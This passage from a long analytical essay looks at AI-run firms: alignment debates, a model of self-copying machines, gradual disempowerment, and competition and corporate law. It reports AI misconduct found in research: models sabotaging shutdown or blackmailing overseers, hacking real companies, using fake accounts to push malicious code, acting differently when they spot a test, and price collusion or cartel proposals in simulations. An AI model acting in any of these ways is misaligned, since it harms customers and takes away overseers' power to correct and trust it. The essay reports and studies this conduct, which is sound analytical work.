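Critch also objected to treating alignment as something an AI system either has or lacks. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero, and even 10,000 times gives about 0.37. This arithmetic fits a company only if small errors build on one another and nobody corrects them, so an owner who carefully checks the results once a year could prevent much of the damage.

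Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees but considered these companies very poorly aligned, because their AI systems know they could do something much better for the owners and don't do it. Keeping a board happy with each decision while drifting away from what it really wants was, for Christiano, a central example of misalignment. Christiano still expected many customers to be fairly content with such systems, which would pass audits and appear to do good work, so commercial pressure might not make them safe.

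Much of the dispute was therefore about what to work on. Christiano wanted researchers to make each AI system do what its owner intends, while Critch wanted more of them to study how companies and countries could bargain. Another commenter asked why loyal AI executives who could see the danger couldn't negotiate a slowdown themselves. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that a handful of governments have the power to force a slowdown and already regulate companies over much smaller matters. He said honest AI advisers would tell those governments' leaders that an unchecked race would kill them too. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually loosen their control over AI until humanity died out this century.

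### What does it cost to look after people?

An owner who spends money on people has less to invest and so falls behind other owners, but Christiano thought this effect was tiny. Christiano estimated that if owners on average save 99 per cent of their income and one saves only 95 per cent, that owner's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the fall is closer to a third, and that owner is still about 6,900 times richer than at the start.

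Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but expected companies that ignored human values to gain an important lead early on. In Critch's example, two cultures compete, and a group within one starts to put efficient business ahead of everything else. The change is too gradual to alarm anyone. That culture becomes more productive, so the other copies its companies or invests in them. The production sides of the two cultures then cooperate well with each other, because a simple goal such as output is easier to agree on than what makes a good life.

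Christiano didn't see why the ruthless group would get ahead, since people who care about human welfare can also reinvest. It was also unclear why the industries of rival countries would help each other. An American washing-machine maker that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. But two loyal companies would do that too, and their owners would benefit. The motor maker and the assembler, for example, could do it by agreeing on a fixed fee.

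The exchange ended without agreement. Critch never showed where the large early advantage would come from, unless it comes from using AI systems that nobody has made reliable. Christiano wanted to solve that problem first. His figures assume that owners can still direct their wealth, which was the point in dispute. They also cover the money spent on people but not the time spent on supervision. An assembler could easily afford to give away 5 per cent of its income, but it might lose half its orders if its board takes a day over contracts that rivals sign in seconds.

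Loyalty to shareholders doesn't protect everyone, either. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price while poisoning the town where its shareholders live. Customers have even less protection. Claude Opus 5 was arguably serving its owner well when it tried to form price cartels in Vending-Bench.

### Machines that copy themselves

A small fault can also spread without any race between boards. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a model of this with self-copying machines. Imagine robots that can make either washing machines or other robots. Each robot wears out after one production period, so it has to build one replacement to keep the number of robots steady. Its software determines how many robots it builds before it switches to washing machines, and it installs the same software in every robot it builds. People decide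 only how much electricity it gets. Then a copying error creates a few robots that build slightly more than one replacement each.

If buyers can read the robots' software perfectly, prices can keep the fault from spreading. Nobody pays for faulty robots, so a factory loses money if it gives one enough electricity to build extra copies of itself. If buyers can't tell robots apart at all, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others and multiply faster.

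The interesting case is in between, where buyers get an imperfect measurement of how many robots each robot has built. Suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. A sound robot builds exactly one replacement, so its reading can't exceed 1.1. Buyers scrap all the replacements built by any robot with a higher reading. (These figures are invented, but the calculation follows the proof by Ely and Szentes.)

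| Replacements a faulty robot builds | Chance that buyers detect it | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

Robots with a large fault die out, but those with a small one spread. If the measurement were ten times as accurate, only robots that built fewer than about 1.0002 replacements would spread. Ely and Szentes prove that no imperfect measurement is good enough. In the only stable outcome, the robots use all the electricity to make robots, and people get no washing machines.

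Ely and Szentes show that faulty machines can invade a healthy economy and that nothing can invade the final one. They don't describe how the economy gets from one state to the other, so their result gives no timescale. At the rate in the second row, the number of faulty robots takes about 140 generations to double, which would be 700 years if a robot lasted five years.

The result also depends on the strong assumptions that machines copy their own software, that people can't repair it or reinstall a clean version, and that electricity has no use except to run machines. It depends on the distribution of measurement errors too. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect 5 per cent of the robots that built 1.01 replacements, and robots of that type would die out. The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, makes the more general point that evolution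 needn't make AI systems selfish, because the outcome depends on selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Developers control it at present, since they can install agents from a stored version of a model. The assumptions about software would become more realistic if AI systems trained their successors with little human checking.

The model supports Critch's view that a slight misalignment can matter enormously, though the fault lies in the individual machines, as Christiano maintained. It also shows that ownership may not be enough to protect consumers, since those in the model end up with nothing even though they own every firm and all the electricity.

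### What shareholders can see

Shareholders would have similar trouble telling a loyal AI executive from a disloyal one. Patel predicts in *What fully automated firms will look like* that the AI systems running a company will "suddenly know everything" while its shareholders know "roughly nothing". Shareholders know little about most companies today too, but the managers know different things and sometimes quarrel or talk to journalists. If one AI executive absorbed everything its copies learned, there might be no insider with a different opinion. The copies might also communicate directly in the model's internal code. Patel suspects it will be useful to make them compress their thoughts into something more like words. These needn't belong to any human language, so an auditor might still be unable to read the company's correspondence.

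Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI agent to writing an incomplete contract. Owners can use their residual control rights, such as the right to replace an AI executive, only if they notice that something is wrong and the executive lets them act. In tests from 2025 that Hadfield and Koh cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

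If the assembler reports a profit of £10 million and promises shareholders £4 million of it, they can easily check whether the money arrives. It is harder to judge whether the firm used the other £6 million well. The agents may have spent it on a motor factory that will pay for itself, or on expansion for its own sake, and the accounts could look the same for years. Shareholders could use a second AI agent to audit the first, but it should probably come from another developer, or it might share the first one's weaknesses, as Seymour Cash did in Anthropic's shop.

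### When nobody needs the workers

Even firms with loyal agents might serve people less well once they no longer need human workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 per cent. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have that money mainly because firms need their work.

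Workers can also refuse to cooperate. A strike at the motor factory stops washing machine production, so the owner has to listen, but a strike would achieve nothing if agents and robots did all the work. Governments have depended on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues consider this an important reason why states introduced mass education and wider political rights. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies' profits would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

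Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people live well on investments or government payments but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that shape the economy. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities even as total output grows. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

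The argument is hard to test because no society has ever stopped needing human labour. Governments already support pensioners, most of whom don't work, but pensioners vote and have working relatives. Elections and property rights wouldn't disappear as soon as firms stopped needing workers, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to change laws and public opinion, which would weaken these protections. A lot therefore depends on whether people secure a claim on the profits while governments and firms still need them.

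### Who would buy the washing machines?

A reader of Patel's essay objected that a company that replaces an engineer also removes a customer from the rest of the economy. Google earns its money from advertisers, who need customers able to afford their products. Even if full automation would reduce companies' sales overall, the assembler has little reason to hold back, because its 2,000 workers buy very few of its washing machines. Each company saves its own wage bill but loses customers mainly when other companies automate.

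Total spending doesn't have to fall when wages do. Suppose 100 households have a combined income of £5 million, made up of £3 million in wages, which they share equally, and £2 million in profits, which go to ten of them. Automation then doubles output and eliminates wages. The ten households now receive the whole £10 million. They don't need 100 washing machines, so they buy yachts, or shares in new data centres, and factories adapt. A 30 per cent tax on profits, divided equally, would give every household £30,000, which is what each used to earn in wages.

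In Ely and Szentes's model, nobody earns a wage even at the start. People live on profits and the sale of electricity, and as long as the machines are sound, they consume as much as the economy can sustainably provide. Consumer demand can therefore survive without wages, but only if firms pay out some of their profits and people either own something valuable or receive a share from those who do. If firms reinvest everything, they mostly buy from one another. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that seems to thrive by the usual measures while almost all its activity serves AI operations. Few customers in that economy would be people, even if its firms treated their customers very well.

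### Do today's models do what their owners intend?

In the trials of AI-run businesses, agents lost money mostly because they were gullible or forgetful, and they showed little sign of pursuing aims of their own. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. Another post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, takes the opposite view of current models, but it lists secretly steering money to causes they like and strategically covering up their mistakes among the things they generally don't do. That is fairly reassuring for shareholders, although one reader thought that Claude Mythos Preview had already contradicted an item on the list.

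The evidence on more serious misbehaviour comes mainly from tests. The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that the most worrying behaviour appears only in stress tests built to provoke it, but that researchers can't fully explain it or be confident of preventing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the computer systems of real companies or other outsiders during tests that year. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

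These four cases are weak evidence of disloyalty, since the models were carrying out hacking exercises and had false information about where they were. They are more worrying as evidence of poor judgement, because an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation could empty a real company's bank account.

Another case is harder to excuse. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested. In the latter case, their good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to how they would run a company.

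Anthropic has become slightly less confident about its own models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, but acknowledges that they may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

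In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but METR published it without redactions and with its conclusions unchanged.

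A low risk of catastrophe is also a modest standard for a company's management. Agents could waste shareholders' money or overcharge customers for years without causing what Anthropic or METR would count as a catastrophe. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models' abilities were limited, much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. Agents that could run the assembler, the motor factory and the copper mine without human help would have far fewer of those limits.

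## What competition law can still reach

Competition law applies to companies whoever or whatever manages them, so an AI-run washing-machine assembler needs clearance for a large takeover just as a human-run one does. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have merger control, rules on firms with great market power, and rules on agreements between rivals. The EU and the UK also have special rules for large digital platforms.

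| | What triggers it | What the authority must prove | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | An acquisition | Probable harm to competition | A ban, a forced sale of part of the business, or conditions |
| Monopoly and dominance | Suspect conduct by a powerful firm | Market power, and unlawful use of it | Orders, damages, fines in the EU and UK, rarely a break-up |
| Platform rules (EU and UK) | Official designation of a platform | Breach of a specific duty | Orders and fines |
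| Agreements | Dealings between rivals | An agreement, and often its harmful effect | Fines, damages, prison for some cartels |

### Merger control

In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must report most deals worth more than $133.9 million before completing them. To block a deal, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Department of Justice has to persuade a judge. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) apply similar tests but can block a deal themselves.

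The current American merger guidelines date from 2023, and the Trump administration has kept them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued that guidelines would be nearly worthless if every new administration changed them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Navigating the Evolving Global Antitrust Landscape*. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, updated in July 2026, describes the guidelines as still shaping merger review. Under them, the agencies may oppose a merger that would let a firm limit its rivals' access to something they need, and they usually infer that a supplier with more than half of its market has monopoly power. They can also consider a series of acquisitions together, which would matter if an AI-run conglomerate bought fifty small suppliers one by one.

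The European Commission is rewriting its merger guidelines. Its April 2026 draft focuses more on how mergers affect innovation and investment, and the Commission planned to finish by the end of the year, according to the law firm Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026).

A recent European case closely resembles the washing-machine example. The investment firm Carlyle owned one of only two companies in the world that supplied polysulfide sealants for aircraft, and it wanted to buy BASF Coatings, which used them. The Commission worried that Carlyle would then cut off BASF Coatings' competitors, who had no good alternative and could have switched only at extremely high cost. Carlyle agreed to sell its whole polysulfides business, including a factory in Germany, and the Commission approved the deal in the second quarter of 2026. Dechert put the time from announcement to decision at about 7.8 months.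 The formal review took only 35 working days, and the companies spent most of the time before it preparing to notify the deal.

### Growth without an acquisition

None of this applies to an assembler that doesn't acquire anything. If it copies its AI engineers, builds a motor factory on an empty site and stops ordering from its old supplier, it has no merger to report. The supplier may close, and the result may look much like a takeover.

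It can be unclear whether merger law applies when a firm takes over another company's people and know-how without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its technology. The CMA decided that this counted as a merger but cleared it. An assembler that hired a motor maker's whole engineering team might therefore face a review. But if the assembler's AI agents learned to design motors from textbooks and dismantled machines, nothing would have passed between the companies for a merger review to examine.

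Merger control would still matter where the assembler needs something it can't reproduce, such as the motor maker's thirty years of failure records. It therefore works better against a conglomerate that grows by buying scarce data and mines than against one that grows by copying skills.

### Monopoly and dominance

The authorities can act against a powerful firm without waiting for it to make an acquisition. In the United States they must prove that the firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals. The Supreme Court has long held that growth through a better product or business skill is lawful. European and British law also allow a firm to be dominant but forbid it to abuse that position, and the European courts usually presume dominance when a firm has more than half of a market.

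A conglomerate could become enormous without meeting either test. Suppose it makes a tenth of each of the country's products, including washing machines, motors and bicycles. It produces a tenth of the economy's output and probably has a great deal of political influence, but it isn't dominant in any single market.

The American and European rules also differ on how a dominant firm must treat its competitors. American courts rarely force a monopolist to supply a rival. A monopolist with no duty to supply can usually also charge so much for motors that the rival can't profit from washing machines. In Europe, such a squeeze can be illegal even if the firm has no duty to supply. But a rival that wants a European court to order supply must normally show that it can't do without the input and that refusal would eliminate competition.

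The American case against Google's search engine shows what dominance law can achieve and how long it takes. The Department of Justice and several states sued in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google, which handled about 90 per cent of American searches, had illegally protected its monopoly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. Google had paid $26.3 billion for such deals in 2021. The judge accepted that Google had built the best search engine, but the deals denied competitors the users and data they needed to improve theirs.

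The remedy came in September 2025, almost five years after the lawsuit began. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had brought new competition. He banned exclusive deals for Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google then appealed. The order covers an AI product that didn't exist when the case started, so courts can adapt a remedy to new technology, though slowly.

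Delay can also decide a case. In November 2025 another judge rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had a monopoly in personal social networking. The agency had sued in 2020, but it had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the judgment, and by then TikTok and YouTube were competing strongly for the same users. That may well have been the right result for consumers. A fast-growing AI-run firm would create the opposite problem, because its rivals might close before the court ruled.

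Britain has a power that comes closer to covering internal growth. In a market investigation, the CMA can order changes, including the sale of a business, if it finds that a feature of a market harms competition, even if nobody has broken the law. After an investigation that began in 2007, the CMA's predecessor ordered the airport operator BAA to sell three airports. BAA fought the decision and sold the last of them in 2013. The CMA could in principle use the same power against an assembler that had itself built every motor factory in the country, but it would still have to show harm to competition in a particular market.

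### Rules for large platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some of this delay. The Commission designates very large platforms as "gatekeepers", mostly based on their revenue or market value and their number of users. Gatekeepers must follow a list of rules, such as not ranking their own products above rivals' products. The Commission doesn't have to prove that each breach harmed competition. It can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and for systematic breaches it can temporarily ban it from making acquisitions or order it to sell part of its business.

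But the Act covers only the digital services on a list that lawmakers drew up in 2022. The list includes search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not AI models as such. It also doesn't include motor factories or copper mines.

Under UK law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a firm for up to nine months and, if it finds that the firm has entrenched power in a digital activity, write rules for it. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as such a firm in general search. The designation covers the AI summaries that appear with search results but not the separate Gemini assistant. Laws like this could be useful against an AI company that supplied agents to thousands of businesses, if legislators or regulators extended them to agents. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

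### Could the authorities keep up?

In Davidson's scenario, an AI company's physical capital might double in between a month and a year. The table shows how much a firm would grow during some typical legal proceedings.

| Proceeding | Time taken | Growth if capital doubles yearly | Growth if it doubles quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlyle's purchase of BASF Coatings | 7.8 months | 1.6 times | 6 times |
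| Average major US merger investigation, early 2026 | 9.9 months | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| US merger investigation and trial, upper estimate | 22 months | 3.6 times | 161 times |
| Google search case, lawsuit to remedy | 58 months | 29 times | Over 600,000 times |

The American merger figures come from Dechert. A firm would run out of land, metal or customers long before it reached the last growth figure. Even doubling every year would be far faster than any growth in the trials of AI-run businesses, where the agents mostly struggled to make a profit. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a five-year case may still end in time to help.

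A company generally can't complete a large acquisition while the authorities review it, so delay gives the buyer a reason to cooperate and offer concessions. In a dominance case, the firm usually carries on as before, so delay hurts its rivals instead. Courts and regulators can issue temporary orders, but they need strong early evidence. An AI-run firm that grew by building factories rather than buying companies would face only a dominance case, if it faced any case at all.

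### Coordination without an agreement

Even if no AI-run firm becomes dominant, several could keep prices high together. When Claude Opus 5 proposed price cartels to its competitors in Vending-Bench, a prosecutor could have used its messages as evidence if the companies had been real. Competition law is much harder to apply to agents that keep prices high without ever communicating.

If we use the earlier demand and costs and treat the figures as monthly sales, two assemblers that each pay £20 per motor have these choices.

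| | First assembler sells | Second assembler sells | Price | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 26,667 | 26,667 | £46.67 | £711,000 | £711,000 |
| Both hold back | 20,000 | 20,000 | £60.00 | £800,000 | £800,000 |
| Only the second holds back | 30,000 | 20,000 | £50.00 | £900,000 | £600,000 |

If both are holding back, the first can earn an extra £100,000 this month by selling more. But if the second then returns to normal competition, the first earns £89,000 less in every later month than if both had kept holding back. Two patient agents could each work this out and keep the price at £60 without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is generally legal, because cartel rules require an agreement, or at least some contact through which rivals coordinate.

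Language models do something like this in simulations. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had copies of GPT-4 run competing firms that chose how much to produce and invest, while total output determined the price. The models saw past prices, total output and their own results, but could not communicate. With two identical firms, prices averaged between 10 and more than 80 per cent above the Nash level, at which no firm could earn more by changing only its own decisions (as in the first row of the table).

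In a market of five unequal firms, prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash level. The four larger firms produced less than they would have under normal competition. The smallest, which started with 5 per cent of the market, produced more and benefited from the high prices, sometimes earning more than double its Nash-level profit.

Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the largest firm's model with a simple program that always chose the most profitable output, assuming that its competitors would produce as much as in the previous round. Prices fell. When they replaced the two largest firms' models, which together controlled 60 per cent of the market, prices came very close to the Nash level, although language models still ran the other three firms. The table above suggests why. If the first assembler has to respond this way, the second earns only £600,000 by holding back, because the first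 takes many of the second's lost sales.

This is encouraging for regulators, who would need to supervise only a few firms. But the program in the simulation knew exactly how demand and costs worked, which a regulator wouldn't. Competition authorities also rarely have the power to dictate how much a firm produces. The experiment used an old model and only three runs of each five-firm market. It is also hard to prove that the models were colluding rather than choosing badly. The best evidence of collusion is that GPT-4 found the most profitable output when it faced a simple program, and restricted its output only when it faced copies of itself.

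A newer kind of model gave similar results when agents set prices directly. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its agents tended to collude even after the researchers told them not to. The researchers could also steer the agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not tell the difference from the written reasoning. A court that read both the owner's instructions and the agent's reasoning might therefore find no sign of a plan to collude.

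Riemer and colleagues propose that agents should have to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions that affect markets. Firms would have to show that their agents compete in simulations resembling the markets they will work in. One objection is that the law already lets human managers watch a competitor's prices and match them. They answer that the law tolerates this only because people struggle to keep prices high without talking to each other, a difficulty agents may not share. Another objection is that simple simulations exaggerate the danger of collusion, since real markets have more firms and less predictable demand. They reply that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as stable competitors and regular seasons.

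The proposal's greater weakness is that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have done in Vending-Bench. Two agents that each passed the test alone might also collude when they met. Regular checks on working agents would help with both problems, though officials would still have to estimate the competitive price. According to Riemer and colleagues, California has instead recently passed a law that protects people who sue over collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

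### Separation, equal terms and interoperability

If a firm controls something its rivals need, a government can forbid it to compete with its customers, require it to serve them on equal terms, or require it to make its products work with theirs.

Structural separation is the most drastic of these remedies. It removes the motor maker's reason to favour its own assembly line, and officials don't have to watch every sale afterwards. But it can raise prices. In the earlier example, the integrated monopolist charges £60 for a washing machine. If it were split up and the motor maker openly charged both assemblers £60 per motor, the price of a machine would rise to £73.33. If the motor maker instead negotiated secretly with each assembler, the price would fall to £46.67. So a government would need to know how the firms were likely to bargain before it could tell whether separation would help households.

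For an AI company, separation might mean selling models but not running factories or offering its own coding tools. This would deal with the risk that it kept its best model for its own businesses. But it would also give up the potentially large gains from developing a model and a product together.

A duty to treat everyone equally keeps these gains but is hard to enforce. If the integrated firm has to charge its own assembly line the same price as the rival, it can set both prices at £60. The rival then sells nothing, while the firm's payment to itself is only an entry in its accounts. The rule therefore also needs a price cap. A cap of £25 would leave the rival with 23,333 sales, but the regulator would have to track costs that AI agents might be cutting every month. The firm could also obey the cap but deliver to the rival late. If it supplied an AI model, it could slow the model's responses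 to the rival, which would have the same effect and be harder to notice, although detailed records of every request might help an auditor.

Evidence from American cable television mildly supports access rules, because cable companies' ownership of sports channels still lowered prices where the rules applied. But sports channels change much more slowly than AI models, so regulators had time to learn what a fair price was.

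Authorities in the EU and the United States have often preferred to make merging firms sell assets, because they then don't have to supervise the firms' behaviour for years. American agencies have recently become more willing to accept promises about conduct, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot* (2026). Such promises would be riskier with an AI-run firm if its owners couldn't be sure that its AI agents would keep them.

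Interoperability helps most when the main obstacle is the difficulty of switching suppliers. If agents from different developers could use the same tools and records, an assembler could replace a supplier that treated it badly. In February 2025 the EU's highest court made it easier for companies to win access to a dominant firm's system. Google had refused to let an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that this could be an abuse even if the app could survive without Android Auto, because Google had designed the system for other companies' apps as well as its own. But the ruling came more than six years after the app's developer first asked for access, in 2018. Interoperability also doesn't fix shortages. A standard motor fitting helps an assembler change suppliers only if another supplier has motors to sell.

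These remedies do little about a firm that wins simply because it does everything more cheaply. Its rivals lose even though they can already buy motors and copper on fair terms.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law could also block cooperation that serves a good purpose. Critch thought it would be part of what stops the boards in the production web from agreeing to keep human checks on their AI executives. If our assembler and its competitors all promised that people would review every large contract, each would lose some speed but none would lose orders to the others. A court might treat that promise as an agreement between rivals to work more slowly and charge customers for it.

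The closest real example is the idea of a joint pause in AI development, which Anthropic raised in 2026. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the risk under American law. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A promise between competitors not to develop or release products looks very much like an agreement of that kind.

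Safety may not be an acceptable defense even if a court weighs the benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association defended by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because the law assumes that competition is good and leaves it to Congress to make exceptions. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

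The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is designed. If each company decides for itself to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a company that stops alone may fall behind. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and tell developers when to pause. This is easier to defend than a formal pact, which is the riskiest design. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pact work, such as commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence that an agreement exists.

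On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs treat both remarks as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk.

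Officials have shown little sympathy for a waiver. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause would also protect the leading companies from each other and save them a great deal of money. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), almost none of the competition experts surveyed in November wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what kinds of cooperation are allowed. The FTC and Justice Department had withdrawn their old guidance on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they began a joint inquiry into whether to replace it.

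Competition law may therefore allow two AI-run assemblers to hold back output to raise prices, if they do so without communicating, but forbid them from openly agreeing to hold back for safety. A statute could remove the obstacle to safety measures by requiring every company to keep human checks or to stop at a certain level of risk, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution for AI developers but sees no sign that Congress is about to adopt it.

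## Rules on ownership, registration, liability and tax

Competition law is one of several ways to restrain an AI-run washing-machine assembler. A court can make its owner pay damages, a registrar can strike it off, a bank can freeze its account and an inspector can close its factory. Such measures depend on the firm having an owner, a company registration, assets, a licence, a bank account or a physical site. A firm with no owner might also operate without one or two of the others.

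### Can a company exist without a person behind it?

No AI system has legal personhood yet, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). But an AI system that controlled a company could use the company's. The law professor Shawn Bayern first described how in 2014, and *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) defends the idea against critics. It relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of company whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs more or less as they like in a private operating agreement. There are four steps:

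1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The remaining company has no owner, but it can still own a motor factory, sign contracts and sue its customers. The software running it doesn't need to be sophisticated, but it needs a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

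In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer objected to the last step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so he argued that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern replied that the definition doesn't apply where the context requires otherwise, and that the same statute sometimes lets a company continue without members. This shows that a company can lack members for a while, but not that a court would let it do so for fifty years.

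A founder can avoid the problem, though, by making two LLCs each other's only member. Or the founder can pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. The company then has many owners on paper, but none of them can direct it. Bayern thinks one permissive state would be enough, because other states leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the place where it was formed.

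In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki describes filing paperwork, which Delaware accepted, for a corporation with no board of directors and an LLC as its manager. The eight foreign jurisdictions that LoPucki examined were stricter. All of them required a company to have a shareholder or member from the start, although this could be another company, and all but the Cayman Islands and a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates required a human director or manager. But professional nominees will sit on a board, follow instructions and resign on request. Two had each appeared in official records as directors of more than 4,000 companies.

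Bayern saw few dangers in ownerless companies, since software could already do the same things with the help of one willing person. LoPucki thought the lack of an owner mattered a great deal. Even an unscrupulous owner would refuse to do some things and could go to prison, and a court could trace several copies of a company back to the same owner. LoPucki therefore expected ownerless companies to be most successful in crime. A conglomerate that makes washing machines would gain less from having no owner, because it needs customers and suppliers who will deal with it for years.

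### Banning AI from owning and managing

Some American states have passed laws declaring that AI is not a person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and laws in four of them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

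These laws probably won't stop an AI-run firm. According to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors of Tennessee's law mentioned companies that had appointed robots as chief executives. But the law, which FastDemocracy dates to April 2026, only excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person". AI Frontiers points out that none of the four laws addresses whether a company can have a manager that isn't a person. An AI system doesn't need legal personhood to make a company's decisions, because the company already has it.

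Bills in Ohio and Missouri go further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers and from owning property. Anything an AI system earned would belong to the person responsible for it, and its owner or user would be liable for any harm it caused. Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, describes similar bans in Missouri's Senate Bill 859. Neither state was among the four with laws in force in September.

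Our assembler could comply with the Ohio bill by appointing a human manager who signed whatever the agents proposed. The bill also counts companies as owners, so a company with no members could be the agents' responsible owner. And if other states' companies remain subject to their home law, a Delaware company with an AI manager could presumably still sell washing machines in Ohio. A Kentucky proposal would confirm that nobody can use AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). This may do more good than the Ohio bill because it targets the people behind a company, but only where a company has people behind it.

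### Registering agents to their owners

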